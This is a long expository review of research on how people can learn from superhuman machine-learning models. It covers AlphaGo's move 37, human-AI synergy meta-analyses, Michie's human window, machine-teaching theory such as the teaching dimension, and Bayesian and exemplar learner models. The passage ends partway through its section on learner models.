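# What people can learn from a machine-learning model, and how to estimate it in advance

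## What it means to learn from a model, and how learning is measured

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its skill from data or practice rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some models now outperform the best people at things people have studied for centuries, and part of their advantage may come from knowledge that people could learn and use. Research on learning from models studies how much of that knowledge people can acquire, how best to teach it, and whether it's possible to predict which parts are worth teaching. It draws on computer science, cognitive psychology and education research. Many of the experiments use games and puzzles because performance in them is easy to score.

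The standard example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000.

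### Where a model's advantage comes from

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, name three things that can make a model strong: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with ideas people already have, and knowledge people lack. (AlphaZero is AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess and Go from the rules alone.) A student cannot acquire the computing power. If a chess engine finds a win by checking millions of positions, a player can memorise the win but cannot do the checking. A person could in principle learn a new combination of familiar ideas, or an entirely new idea, and use it in a game. The distinction is not always clear, because a plan that took the machine a huge search to find may still follow a recognisable pattern, and a player who learns the pattern can skip the search.

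Schut and colleagues describe the situation with two overlapping sets. M is what the machine "knows", which loosely means the information inside it that helps it perform well, and H is what people know. The overlap, M∩H, is shared knowledge, and H−M is what only people know. M−H is machine-unique knowledge, the useful knowledge that a model has and people do not yet have. Schut and colleagues place move 37 in this set. They argue that most attempts to explain what goes on inside models have tried to fit M into the overlap, which guarantees that the explanations contain only what people already know.

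The sets are mainly an illustration rather than a measurement. Nobody can list everything in H, although chess comes closer than most fields because players have written down their ideas for so long. H also depends on whose knowledge we count, since almost everything in a chess engine is new to a beginner. An idea moves into the overlap once professionals have studied it and can use it.

A single move is also not the same as the knowledge behind it. Someone who has seen move 37 knows what to play in one position that will probably never come up again. The valuable part, if it exists in a form a person can learn, is whatever would let that player find a comparable move in a different game. Schut and colleagues build this into their definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge, which they test by whether passing it on helps another player, human or machine, solve a task.

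### Using a model and learning from it

A chess player who uses an engine for a month might gain any of four things, which the literature often conflates.

The player may simply follow the engine's advice, in which case results improve at once but fall back when the engine is switched off. Or the player may learn to predict the engine's choices, which can be done from superficial patterns ("it often pushes the edge pawn") without understanding why the moves work. The player may also learn when to rely on the engine and when to overrule it. This knowledge about the model may be the most useful kind in a hospital, but a doctor can have it without being any better at reading scans alone. Finally, the player may learn to solve new problems without the engine.

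Only this last result shows that the player has acquired the model's knowledge, because the player has no advice to copy and, since the problems are new, no stored answers to recall. Learning is hardest to distinguish from predicting what the model would do. When a model is stronger than any human judge, its own answers tend to serve as the answer key, so a player gets the same score for finding the right move as for guessing the machine's move. That score is only as reliable as the evidence that the machine's move was better.

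*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper on research into the inner workings of neural networks. It treats deciding when to trust or override a model as a matter of deployment, and learning from superhuman models as a separate use with a separate purpose. It also points out that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, even on the tasks the model is meant to support.

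Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 74 studies of human–AI synergy, meaning how much better a person and an AI do together than the better of the two does alone. On average, the pairs did worse. One reason may be that experiments seldom give people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the design of the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment was a single session with a median of 30 tasks and no practice trials, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

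The re-analysis then compared results with and without feedback. Synergy is in units of Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. A synergy of minus 0.3 means the pair did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better partner.

| Conditions | Number of effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
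| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People who got explanations from the AI but weren't told the right answer did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone, and the interval for this estimate is well below zero. When people got both explanations and feedback on the right answer, the estimate was positive, but it is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes and so learn when the AI is right.

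That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The direction of the results did stay the same when the re-analysis controlled for other study features one at a time. Only three of the ten feedback studies looked at change over the session. The others averaged early and late trials together, so a participant who improves from 50% to 80% looks the same as one who scores 65% throughout.

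All these scores come from people who had the AI's output in front of them, so they are evidence of how people follow advice and judge reliability. They are less useful to anyone interested in teaching, because they cannot show what people could do afterwards on their own. A literature made up of such experiments could miss a great deal of learning, or a complete lack of it.

### Michie's three grades

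The idea that a machine's success should include what it teaches people is older than AlphaGo. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer who had once built a machine out of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses, set it out in 1988. Michie thought people could only take in knowledge that fits what *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as a "human window", whose limits come from how much a brain can compute and store. From there Michie sorted learning systems into three grades:

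- Weak machine learning gets better at its task as it sees more data.
- Strong machine learning also states what it has learned in a form people can understand. Michie assumed that this would be symbolic, such as a written rule.
- Ultra-strong machine learning goes on to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better themselves.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts AlphaGo in the weak grade of this standard, along with most of modern machine learning, because AlphaGo produced moves without explaining them.

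An engineer can establish weak learning from the machine's scores, and can partly establish strong learning by reading its output. Ultra-strong learning, the top grade, depends on whether people improve, so evidence for it has to come from an experiment with people. No one reported such an experiment for thirty years, perhaps because Michie had left open how to measure the improvement.

### The explanation effect

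Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, supplied a formula for it. In words:

explanation effect = mean score of the taught group − mean score of the self-learning group

Both groups study the same examples for a short time, and the taught group also gets the machine's explanation. Everyone then answers new problems of the same kind without the material. The explanation was beneficial if the taught group's score minus the other group's is above zero, and harmful if it is below zero. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives the more recent version, in which the two groups are separate random samples of similar and sufficient size. The ultra-strong grade requires a positive difference, supported by a suitable statistical test. This version also drops Michie's assumption about the form of the explanation. The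 machine's output may be rules, text, pictures or anything else, so the test can also be applied to a system that can only show good moves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 people who have never seen a certain board game answer 20 questions about it and get 40% right, which is the baseline score. Researchers then randomly split them into two groups of 40. In the teaching phase, one group studies ten solved positions, and the other studies the same positions and a short rule that a machine has learned. Both groups then take a transfer test on 20 positions that nobody saw during teaching, with no help or feedback. Suppose a second experiment runs the same way, but with a long and complicated rule.

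| | Self-learning group | Taught group | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| Transfer test, short rule | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Transfer test, long rule | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The long rule did harm, even though the people who studied it improved from 0.40 to 0.45. A researcher who tested only that group would have reported a modest success. The self-learning control group, which studies the ten positions without the explanation, shows that people would have gained three times as much on their own. A before-and-after comparison alone is therefore weak evidence of an explanation's effect, because people also learn from the examples, from practice and from getting used to the test format. Ai and colleagues found a harmful explanation in practice in their 2020 experiments with a simple game.

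Small groups also make it harder to tell an effect from luck. If individual scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 40 people per group the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/40), or about 0.045. An effect of 0.15 is more than three times that. With ten people per group, the standard error doubles to about 0.09, and the same effect could easily be luck.

The baseline shows whether there is room to improve, since people who already play perfectly cannot learn anything measurable. It also corrects for groups that happen to start at different levels. If the taught group had started at 0.45 and the control group at 0.40, the improvement due to the short rule would be (0.70 − 0.45) − (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.10, rather than the 0.15 difference in final scores. Teachability here means this corrected difference, which is how much a given learner improves on unseen problems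 after being taught a piece of knowledge in a given way, beyond what a comparison group gains. When the groups start at the same level, teachability equals the explanation effect.

How new the test problems should be is a matter of judgement. In 2020, Ai and colleagues rotated and flipped positions from the first test, which detects whether people have memorised pictures but requires little generalisation. In 2025, they taught people to look for faults in electrical circuits, then also tested them on blocked water pipes and on searching an ordered list. A positive effect on rotated or flipped positions is much weaker evidence that people learned a general idea than a positive effect on the pipe and list problems.

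Scores during teaching are a poor measure of learning because they can favour the less effective way to teach. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) re-analysed data from an experiment on fractions by Patel, Liu and Koedinger, in which some students practised one type of problem at a time and others practised all types in mixed order. Mixing halved the odds of a correct answer during practice, but multiplied them by 2.35 on a later test without hints or feedback. The interval for the test result runs from 1.0 to 5.5, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

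### Why anyone would want to know in advance

Experiments like these are slow, and they get slower as the knowledge gets more advanced, because the people able to absorb it are few and busy. When Schut and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, each player had time for only three or four. The researchers spread the ideas widely because it was hard to know beforehand which ones people could learn. Ordinary teaching has the same problem on a larger scale. MacLellan cites an estimate that there are trillions of possible ways to design instruction, while an experiment comparing two of them shows only which one worked better.

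Researchers want to predict what is worth teaching, and to whom. Judging an explanation by whether it looks good is easy but can mislead. In the 2025 study by Ai and colleagues, explanations that AI judges rated highly gave people no advantage over self-learning. Short explanations written by experts did help, but only for learners who started out stronger.

A more serious option is a learner model, an explicit and usually mathematical account of how a person's answers change with the examples or explanations they receive. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) separates simulating performance, which means reproducing a student's typical successes and errors at one moment, from simulating learning, which means reproducing how those successes and errors change with practice, feedback and forgetting. A learner model needs to simulate learning, because a program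 can copy a twelve-year-old's mistakes convincingly and still be useless for choosing the next lesson.

MacLellan's own model is an example of the second kind. It starts with basic arithmetic and no knowledge of fractions. When it can't solve a problem, it asks for a demonstration, say a 6 in the denominator box, and searches for operations that would produce that 6, such as multiplying the two denominators. It stores the procedure without the specific numbers, and later feedback adjusts when to use it and how much to rely on it. In a simulation of the fractions experiment, with no human scores to train on, the model correctly predicted that mixed practice would lead to worse performance during teaching and better performance on the test.

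The simulation overestimated the benefit on the test, with an odds ratio of 7.75 against 2.35 for the students. Every simulated learner also failed its first problem, while only about 54% of the students did. The students already knew some fractions. MacLellan describes ways to give a model the right starting knowledge, but they require data from human learners, which don't exist for a lesson nobody has taught yet.

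## Theory: how few examples can teach a concept, and what human limits change

A teacher who knows which ideas a learner will consider, and how the learner reacts to each example, can calculate the shortest lesson that leads to the right idea before teaching it. Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1990, mostly with idealised learners that never forget an example or make a mistake. Their results give a minimum length for a lesson and show how much worse a teacher can do by misjudging the learner. To apply these results to people, we also need to know how much a person can hold in mind and carry out, a question Donald Michie was already asking in the 1970s.

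### The teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defined the standard measure of how few examples can teach a concept. A concept here is a rule that sorts items into positive and negative, such as "mushrooms that are safe to eat". The learner starts with a list of candidate concepts, one of which is the target. The teacher knows the target but can only show items with their correct labels. Each example rules out the candidates that label it differently, and the lesson is complete when only the target is left.

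The teaching dimension of a list of concepts C is the number of examples that the hardest concept on the list needs:

TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C

Goldman and Kearns require the lesson to work for every learner whose guesses fit the examples so far. Without this condition, the teacher and learner could agree in advance on a numbering of the items and concepts, and the teacher could show item 37 to mean "concept 37", whatever the item's label. The measure would then be meaningless, because one example would be enough to teach any concept.

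If points are numbered from 1 to 100 and every point from some threshold upwards is positive, there are 101 possible thresholds, including the two that make the points all positive or all negative. A teacher can always identify the right one with two adjacent examples. If the threshold is 62, showing that 61 is negative and 62 is positive rules out every other threshold.

A learner who has no teacher but can ask for the label of any point does best by asking about the middle of the remaining range, which removes about half the candidates each time. Six questions can separate only 2⁶ = 64 candidates, so the learner may need seven. If labelled points arrive at random, the learner has to wait for both 61 and 62, which takes on average about 67 points if none repeats and 150 if points can repeat.

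The advantage of having a teacher grows with the precision required. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through the same problem on a continuous line from 0 to 1, where the learner must locate the threshold to within 0.001.

| How the learner gets examples | 100 points, exact threshold | Continuous line, error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher chooses them | 2 | 2 |
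| The learner asks, halving the range | up to 7 | about 10 |
| They arrive at random | about 67 on average, without repeats | on the order of 1,000 |

Some simple concepts take many examples to teach. For instance, a learner might know that either all of the same 100 points are positive or exactly one is negative. A teacher can teach "only point 37 is negative" by showing point 37, but has to show all 100 points to teach "all the points are positive", because each one rules out only one alternative. This is the worst case for a list of that size, since Goldman and Kearns prove that a teacher can always single out one of N concepts with at most N − 1 examples.

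They also prove that in such extreme cases, the difficulty comes from a single concept. If our learner did not consider "no exceptions" possible, one example would be enough to teach any of the others. The number of examples needed therefore depends on both the concept and what else the learner thinks might be true. To shorten the lesson, Goldman and Kearns suggest teaching a neighbouring concept first, then listing the items on which the two differ. To teach "no exceptions", the teacher could first teach "only point 37 is negative" with one example, then correct the label of point 37.

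The difficulty of teaching a concept is also quite separate from the difficulty of learning it from random data. The usual measure of learning difficulty is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the candidate concepts can label in every possible way. In the example with exceptions, this dimension is 1, while the teaching dimension is 100. Goldman and Kearns also construct the reverse case, in which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension grows with the number of concepts but one example is always enough to teach a concept, because each concept has its own item that no other concept labels positive. The amount of data a model needed to learn something is therefore a poor guide to how many examples it takes to teach it.

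Finding the shortest lesson can be difficult. Each example rules out some wrong candidates, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the same as the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A teacher may have to settle for an approximate answer.

### Choosing examples for a particular learner

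Goldman and Kearns count examples and insist on perfect success. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, replaced this with a more general problem. Choose the teaching set D, the examples shown to the learner, to minimise

loss(learner after seeing D, target) + effort(D)

The loss measures how far the learner ends up from the target. The effort measures how hard the examples are to make, present and absorb. The learner's optimisation problem is often nested inside the teacher's, because the learner looks for the idea that best fits the examples while the teacher looks for the examples that will lead the learner to the right idea. To choose those examples, the teacher needs a learner model that predicts the result of any possible lesson. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the teacher requires zero loss and effort is the number of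 examples.

The effort term can change which examples are best. One of Zhu's learners must find a threshold but has trouble telling similar items apart. The teacher shows one item on each side of the threshold, a distance ε apart. A smaller gap leaves less doubt about where the threshold is, but makes the items harder to distinguish. Zhu combines the doubt and the difficulty as log ε + c/ε, where c measures how poor the learner's perception is. The derivative, 1/ε − c/ε², is zero at ε = c, so the best gap is c. If the threshold is at 0.62 and c is 0.05, the teacher should show items at 0.595 and 0.645. A learner with perfect perception would learn more from a closer pair.

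Sometimes it is best for the teacher to show no examples. In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has to decide which of two overlapping bell curves produces the data, one centred slightly left of zero and the other slightly right. The learner starts at 50–50, and the correct answer is the left curve. If the teacher cannot show values below −1, the best choice is to show −1 repeatedly, which raises the learner's confidence in the left curve to 73% after one example, 88% after two and 95% after three. If the effort of each example counts as 0.1 on the scale Zhu uses for the loss, the teacher should stop after two. If it counts as 0.5, even the first example isn't worth showing. This could easily happen with experts who have little time, like the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study.

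### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

All of this assumes that the teacher knows how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues show what can go wrong with a learner that estimates the slope of a line through zero by ridge regression. This method pulls estimates towards zero to avoid overreacting to the data, and a number λ sets the strength of the pull. After one example (x, y), the learner's estimate is

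slope = xy / (x² + λ)

Suppose the true slope is 1. If λ is 0, the teacher can show the point (1, 1), which lies on the line. If λ is 1, that point gives an estimate of 0.5, so the teacher shows (1, 2) instead and the learner estimates exactly 1. But if the teacher has misjudged the learner's λ, the same example gives the wrong slope. The learner would estimate 2/3 if λ were really 2, or 2 if λ were really 0.

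The point (1, 2) isn't on the line, so the teacher has given a false answer to cancel out the learner's bias. Zhu and colleagues point out that doing this to students may raise ethical questions. It also gives the right estimate only if the teacher has guessed λ correctly. The true but more extreme example (10, 10) gives an estimate of 0.990 if λ is 1 and 0.980 if λ is 2. Neither is exact, but the result depends much less on the teacher's guess. When a teacher has only a rough model of the learner, a lesson that works reasonably well for many learners may be better than one that is perfect only if the model is right.

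A teacher can also ask questions before teaching. *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022) tested this with simulated learners. The teacher starts with a guess at λ, gives the learner a short lesson designed for that guess and then sets a test item. It improves the guess by comparing the learner's answer with the answer expected under that guess. With ridge regression, teachers that guessed at random could leave the learner with arbitrarily large errors, and the problem got worse as the range of possible learners grew. After five rounds of questions, the errors were minimal.

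The same experiment with support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two categories, found no real difference between a teacher that asked questions, one that guessed and one that did not teach at all. Learners separated the categories in every case, probably because the categories were cleanly separable and many different boundaries would work. A wrong learner model matters most when the target is precise and examples are few. In both of Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, the teacher had only one unknown number to find, while a person differs from the teacher's assumptions in many more ways.

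One such difference is that people may know they are being taught. In the example with exceptions, a learner who trusts the teacher might assume that the teacher would have shown any exception. The teacher could then convey "no exceptions" with one positive example instead of 100. Zhu and colleagues describe versions of the teaching dimension for learners who share an order of preference among concepts with their teacher, and these learners need fewer examples. They also report that developmental psychologists have found many cases in which children are sensitive to whether someone is trying to teach them. But a person who assumes that any exception would have been shown could be misled by examples that a program picked at random.

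### One set of examples for many learners

A book, a video or a set of chess puzzles has to use the same examples for everyone. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher generally cannot teach a varied class perfectly this way, even if the teacher knows exactly how each student learns. The teacher has to choose between minimising the worst-off student's error and minimising the average error.

The ridge learners show how much this choice matters. Suppose some students in a class have λ = 1 and others have λ = 2. The true slope is still 1, and the teacher can show one example with x = 1.

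| Teacher's aim | Value of y shown | Students with λ = 1 learn | Students with λ = 2 learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for λ = 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Smallest worst-case error | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Smallest average squared error, class split evenly | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Smallest average squared error, 90% have λ = 1 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.68 |

When nine students in ten have λ = 1, the lesson with the best average result barely helps the rest. More examples can bring both groups closer to the target, but no finite set gives both exactly the right slope. Splitting the class into these two groups would solve the problem, and Zhu and colleagues mention research that uses this kind of model to study class sizes and whether to group students by ability.

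Measuring teachability with a group average presents the same difficulty. A small average gain could mean that everyone learned a little, or that the lesson helped only some people, as the experts' explanations did in the 2025 circuit study.

### What the counts leave out

The number of examples is also a poor guide to how hard each one is to use. Suppose a mushroom has 20 yes-or-no features and is safe to eat only if three of them have the right values. For rules of this type, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of features that matter and n is the total number. With r = 3 and n = 20, five examples are enough.

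The first two are safe mushrooms that share the three important features and differ in the other 17, which shows that those 17 are irrelevant. The other three are poisonous, and each has one of the important features changed, which shows that all three are necessary. Together, the five mushrooms eliminate all but one of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible rules, since a rule can require each of the 20 features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it.

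A computer can do this easily. A person would have to compare two mushrooms that look almost completely different, notice the three features they share, and remember them while looking at the next three. Five examples may well be too few for most people, even though they contain all the necessary information. In 2018, Zhu and colleagues listed teaching students with limited memory or computing power as an open problem, because most models of teaching put no such limits on the learner.

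### Michie's human window

*Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) approaches human limits by starting instead from knowledge already stored in machines. It begins with a 1977 computing conference in Toronto, where Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The program had worked backwards through every possible position, about four million, and stored the best move for each in a table.

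The side with the queen should win from almost every starting position, and chess masters can normally do it against any human opponent. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried and failed to beat the table's defence. They wanted to know the main ideas behind it, but could not get them from Thompson or the program because the table contained only moves.

Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, explain the argument that Michie built on such cases. There are two extreme ways to program this ending. One is a short program that uses the rules of chess to search through every sequence of moves. A person can understand how it works but cannot carry it out, because there are soon too many sequences to keep track of. The other extreme is Thompson's table. A person could look up the position and play the move listed there, but would not know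 why the move was good.

Many other programs lie between these extremes. A chess expert can divide the ending into stages, such as first driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so the player only has to search to the end of the current stage. If each turn offers ten moves, looking 20 turns ahead means examining 10²⁰ sequences. Four stages of five turns each require only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000. That's still too many for a person, but smaller stages or rules of thumb can reduce the number further. Michie's human window is the part of this range where people can both understand the program and carry it out. Michie thought researchers should find out whether each task has such a window.

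Michie was concerned with control as well as teaching. Van Emden and Vellino recount that in the 1970s, the steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept its human operators as supervisors. The operators couldn't make sense of the computer's actions and were tempted to step in when it was working well. They learned to leave it alone, and then failed to step in when they needed to. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warned of the same danger in nuclear power stations and military warning systems, and urged engineers to put comprehensibility ahead of the economical use of machinery. A student who wants to play better must be able to carry out a program as well as understand it, while a supervisor may only need to understand it.

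Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2*, treated intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning, along with accuracy, speed and cost. In a thesis on chess endings, Shapiro reported that earlier programs that learned rules from examples had tended to produce rules that users could not understand. With a more structured method and examples from experts, Shapiro obtained rules that people could understand and that classified the positions correctly.

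None of this defined the window's boundaries precisely. One early program for learning chess endings limited each definition to roughly seven clauses, or separate statements, because short-term memory was thought to hold about seven items. This limit was a reasonable guess, but nobody had derived it from experiments on learning chess.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in their 2020 study of a simple game. A machine-learned rule falls within their "cognitive window" if it is simple enough for people to learn and takes little enough mental effort to apply. They treat a person as searching for a rule that fits the examples, much like the learner in Goldman and Kearns's work, but able to search only a limited number of rules. They propose two conditions, which they call conjectures.

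The first concerns learning the rule. If people can take in at most n clauses, the largest set of possible rules that they can search is

B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Ai and colleagues predict that a rule will do harm if it comes from a set of possible rules larger than B, because people will pick up only part of the rule. In their game, a clause has four possible templates (m = 4), can use two basic relations (p = 2) and can contain at most two conditions (j = 2), so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 rules, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. The same m, p and j determine both B and the size of the set, so checking whether the set is larger than B amounts to counting clauses.

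The second condition is that applying the rule takes less mental work than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues predict no benefit otherwise. To estimate the work, they run each method as a computer program and add up the symbols in every step. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for its name and one for each square, and working out a single legal move takes 34 in their example.

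They tested these ideas with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, for which a program had learned separate rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use "pairs", which are lines where a player has two marks and the third square is empty.

The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Say crosses has two opposite corners, while noughts has the centre and a third corner. Taking the fourth corner gives crosses pairs along two sides of the board and blocks noughts on the diagonal. Noughts can stop only one pair, so crosses wins with the other. The rule meets the first condition because it has two clauses, which is within the limits that Ai and colleagues found for their participants. It meets the second because using it takes less work than working out the answer from scratch. A player without the rule might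 have to check five moves, four replies to each and three moves after that, which makes 60 sequences. A player with the rule only has to count pairs after each of the five moves.

The rule for winning in one move is to make a move that completes a line. It is very short, so it easily passes the first condition. But anyone who knows how the game is won would already check whether each move completes a line. Following the rule takes exactly as much work as solving the problem unaided, so it fails the second condition and should not help. The three-move rule saves work once someone has learned it, but it has seven clauses, so it fails the first condition.

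The estimate of how much mental effort a rule takes has a weakness that could affect these results. Ai and colleagues count a basic operation, such as finding pairs, as a single step and leave out the work inside it. Pairs are easy to see on an ordinary noughts and crosses board, but harder to see in the disguised game, where a line can be three territories with the same resource scattered over different islands. A rule with a low estimate may therefore be tiring to use. The window also gives only two conditions under which a rule will not help, and a rule that avoids both could still fail for other reasons, such as a poorly written explanation.

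The limit on the number of clauses has to be estimated from human data. Ai and colleagues did this by asking participants to describe their strategies in writing and seeing how much of the three-move rule they could explain. Participants recruited online managed about two clauses, and university students about four, but this part of the study included only 30 online participants and 13 students. Their answers also came from the same experiment that the window was supposed to explain, so the good match between the window and the results isn't a successful prediction. To test the window's predictions, researchers would have to measure the limit on one task and use it to predict what similar people can learn on another.

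Even then, the limit would depend on the ideas people already have. The two-move rule is short because it can use the word "pair", which the researchers taught everyone beforehand. Without that word, the rule would need extra clauses to define a pair. A chess grandmaster knows many more such ideas than a beginner, so four clauses could convey far more to the grandmaster. A limit measured on beginners may therefore rule out plans that the grandmaster could learn.

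## Cognitive models of learners, tested by teaching people

Ai and colleagues' cognitive window can rule out some lessons, but a teacher still has to choose among the rest. To do this, researchers build a model of how a person learns, simulate many possible lessons with it, and pick the one with the best predicted result. They then teach that lesson to one group of people and a different lesson, often the same number of examples picked at random, to another. Both groups get the same amount of practice, so a difference in their test scores comes from the choice of examples.

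Teaching people a lesson designed for a model learner tests the model as well as the lesson, because a lesson designed for an unrealistic learner may not suit people. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) suggest using such experiments to choose between theories of learning. If two theories lead to different lessons, the theory whose lesson works better is probably closer to how people learn.

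Most of these experiments use one of four kinds of learner model.

| Learner model | What the learner keeps in mind | Effect of a new example | Numbers the researcher must set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | A probability for every hypothesis | Hypotheses that make the example likely gain probability | Starting probabilities, and how the learner thinks the examples were chosen |
| Exemplar | Every example seen so far | It joins the store, and the learner compares later items with it | c, how quickly similarity falls with distance |
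| Limited memory | Every example, but only a few come to mind at once | The same as above | γ, how much evidence the learner gathers before answering |
| Hypothesis-jumping | One hypothesis at a time | The learner keeps the hypothesis if it fits and otherwise jumps to another | Starting probabilities, and α, how strongly past errors count against a hypothesis |

### Learners who weigh hypotheses

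A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior. After each example, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of seeing that example if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a child hears a new word that could mean "dog" or "dalmatian", and finds both equally likely. There are ten pictures of dogs, only one of which shows a dalmatian, and the teacher shows that one. A learner who only eliminates hypotheses, as in Goldman and Kearns's theory, learns nothing because both meanings fit. But suppose the child assumes the teacher picked at random among the pictures that fit the word. The teacher would then show this picture every time if the word meant "dalmatian", but only one time in ten if it meant "dog". The child's probability for "dalmatian" therefore rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

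The child may also realise that the teacher is trying to help. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(teacher shows example, given concept) ∝ P(learner infers concept, given example)^α

P(learner infers concept, given example) ∝ P(teacher shows example, given concept) × P(concept)

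The number α sets how consistently the teacher picks the most helpful example. Someone teaching "dog" would avoid the dalmatian because it suggests the wrong meaning. With α = 1, one round of this reasoning lowers the chance that a teacher of "dog" would show it from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 100. The child's confidence in "dalmatian" then rises to 0.99. Human teachers seem to choose examples this way. To convey a rectangle's position by marking points inside it, they tend to mark two opposite corners, from which a learner can work out the rest.

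Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, built a similar teacher-student pair from neural networks. They first trained the student on random examples, then kept it fixed while training the teacher to choose examples for it. When they trained both networks together instead, the examples became a private code, much like the numbering trick that Goldman and Kearns had to exclude. In one task, the concepts were properties of drawn shapes, such as "red", and the clearest way to teach a concept was to show two shapes that had only the required properties in common. The teacher trained after its student chose such shapes 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random choice and 0% for the teacher trained jointly with its student.

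Milli and colleagues then tested the two-step teacher on people. They asked 60 crowd workers to learn ten concepts, each a set of lines that clustered around two different lengths. Half saw two random examples of each concept, and half saw two examples chosen by the teacher network. Each person then rated how well five new lines fitted the concept, and a concept counted as learned only if the person was right about all five. People taught by the network learned 18% of the concepts, while those shown random examples learned 8%.

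The gap is statistically clear, but most people in both groups failed. Many apparently assumed that each concept had one typical length, so after seeing a short line and a long line they expected medium lines to belong too. A learner who gives the correct kind of concept almost no prior probability needs far more than two examples to accept it. Results also varied widely, and the best person taught by the network learned 70% of the concepts, compared with 20% for the best person in the random group.

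In a second experiment with the drawn shapes, 80 people took part, and they scored 76% with the network's examples and 71% with random ones. Guessing would give 50%, so random examples alone produced most of the improvement. Here too, people's expectations did not match the student network, because people gave too much weight to colour.

### Learners who compare new items with remembered ones

An exemplar learner forms no hypothesis at all. To classify a new item, the learner compares it with remembered examples and tends to choose the category with the greater total similarity. The usual mathematical version is the Generalized Context Model, in which similarity is exp(−c × distance). In its simplest form, the probability of answering A is

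P(A) = similarity to A examples / (similarity to A examples + similarity to B examples)

Suppose a learner remembers an A item at position 2 on a line and a B item at position 8, and has to classify a new item at 4. The distances are 2 and 4. If c is 0.5, the similarities are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so the probability of answering A is 0.368/0.503, or 0.73. If c is 0.1, the similarities are 0.819 and 0.670, and the probability is only 0.55. After the same lesson, a learner with a c of 0.5 usually gets this item right, while one with a c of 0.1 is close to guessing.

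We can use the model to compare lessons for these two people. Suppose the true boundary is at 5, and the test includes a new item at 1, which is clearly an A.

| Examples shown | P(A) for an item at 1, c = 0.5 | P(A) for an item at 1, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Two examples right beside the boundary are the perfect lesson for Goldman and Kearns's ideal learner but nearly useless for an exemplar learner, because every new item is about equally similar to both examples. Both people in the table learn more from examples that are further apart, but the person with c = 0.5 gains much more.

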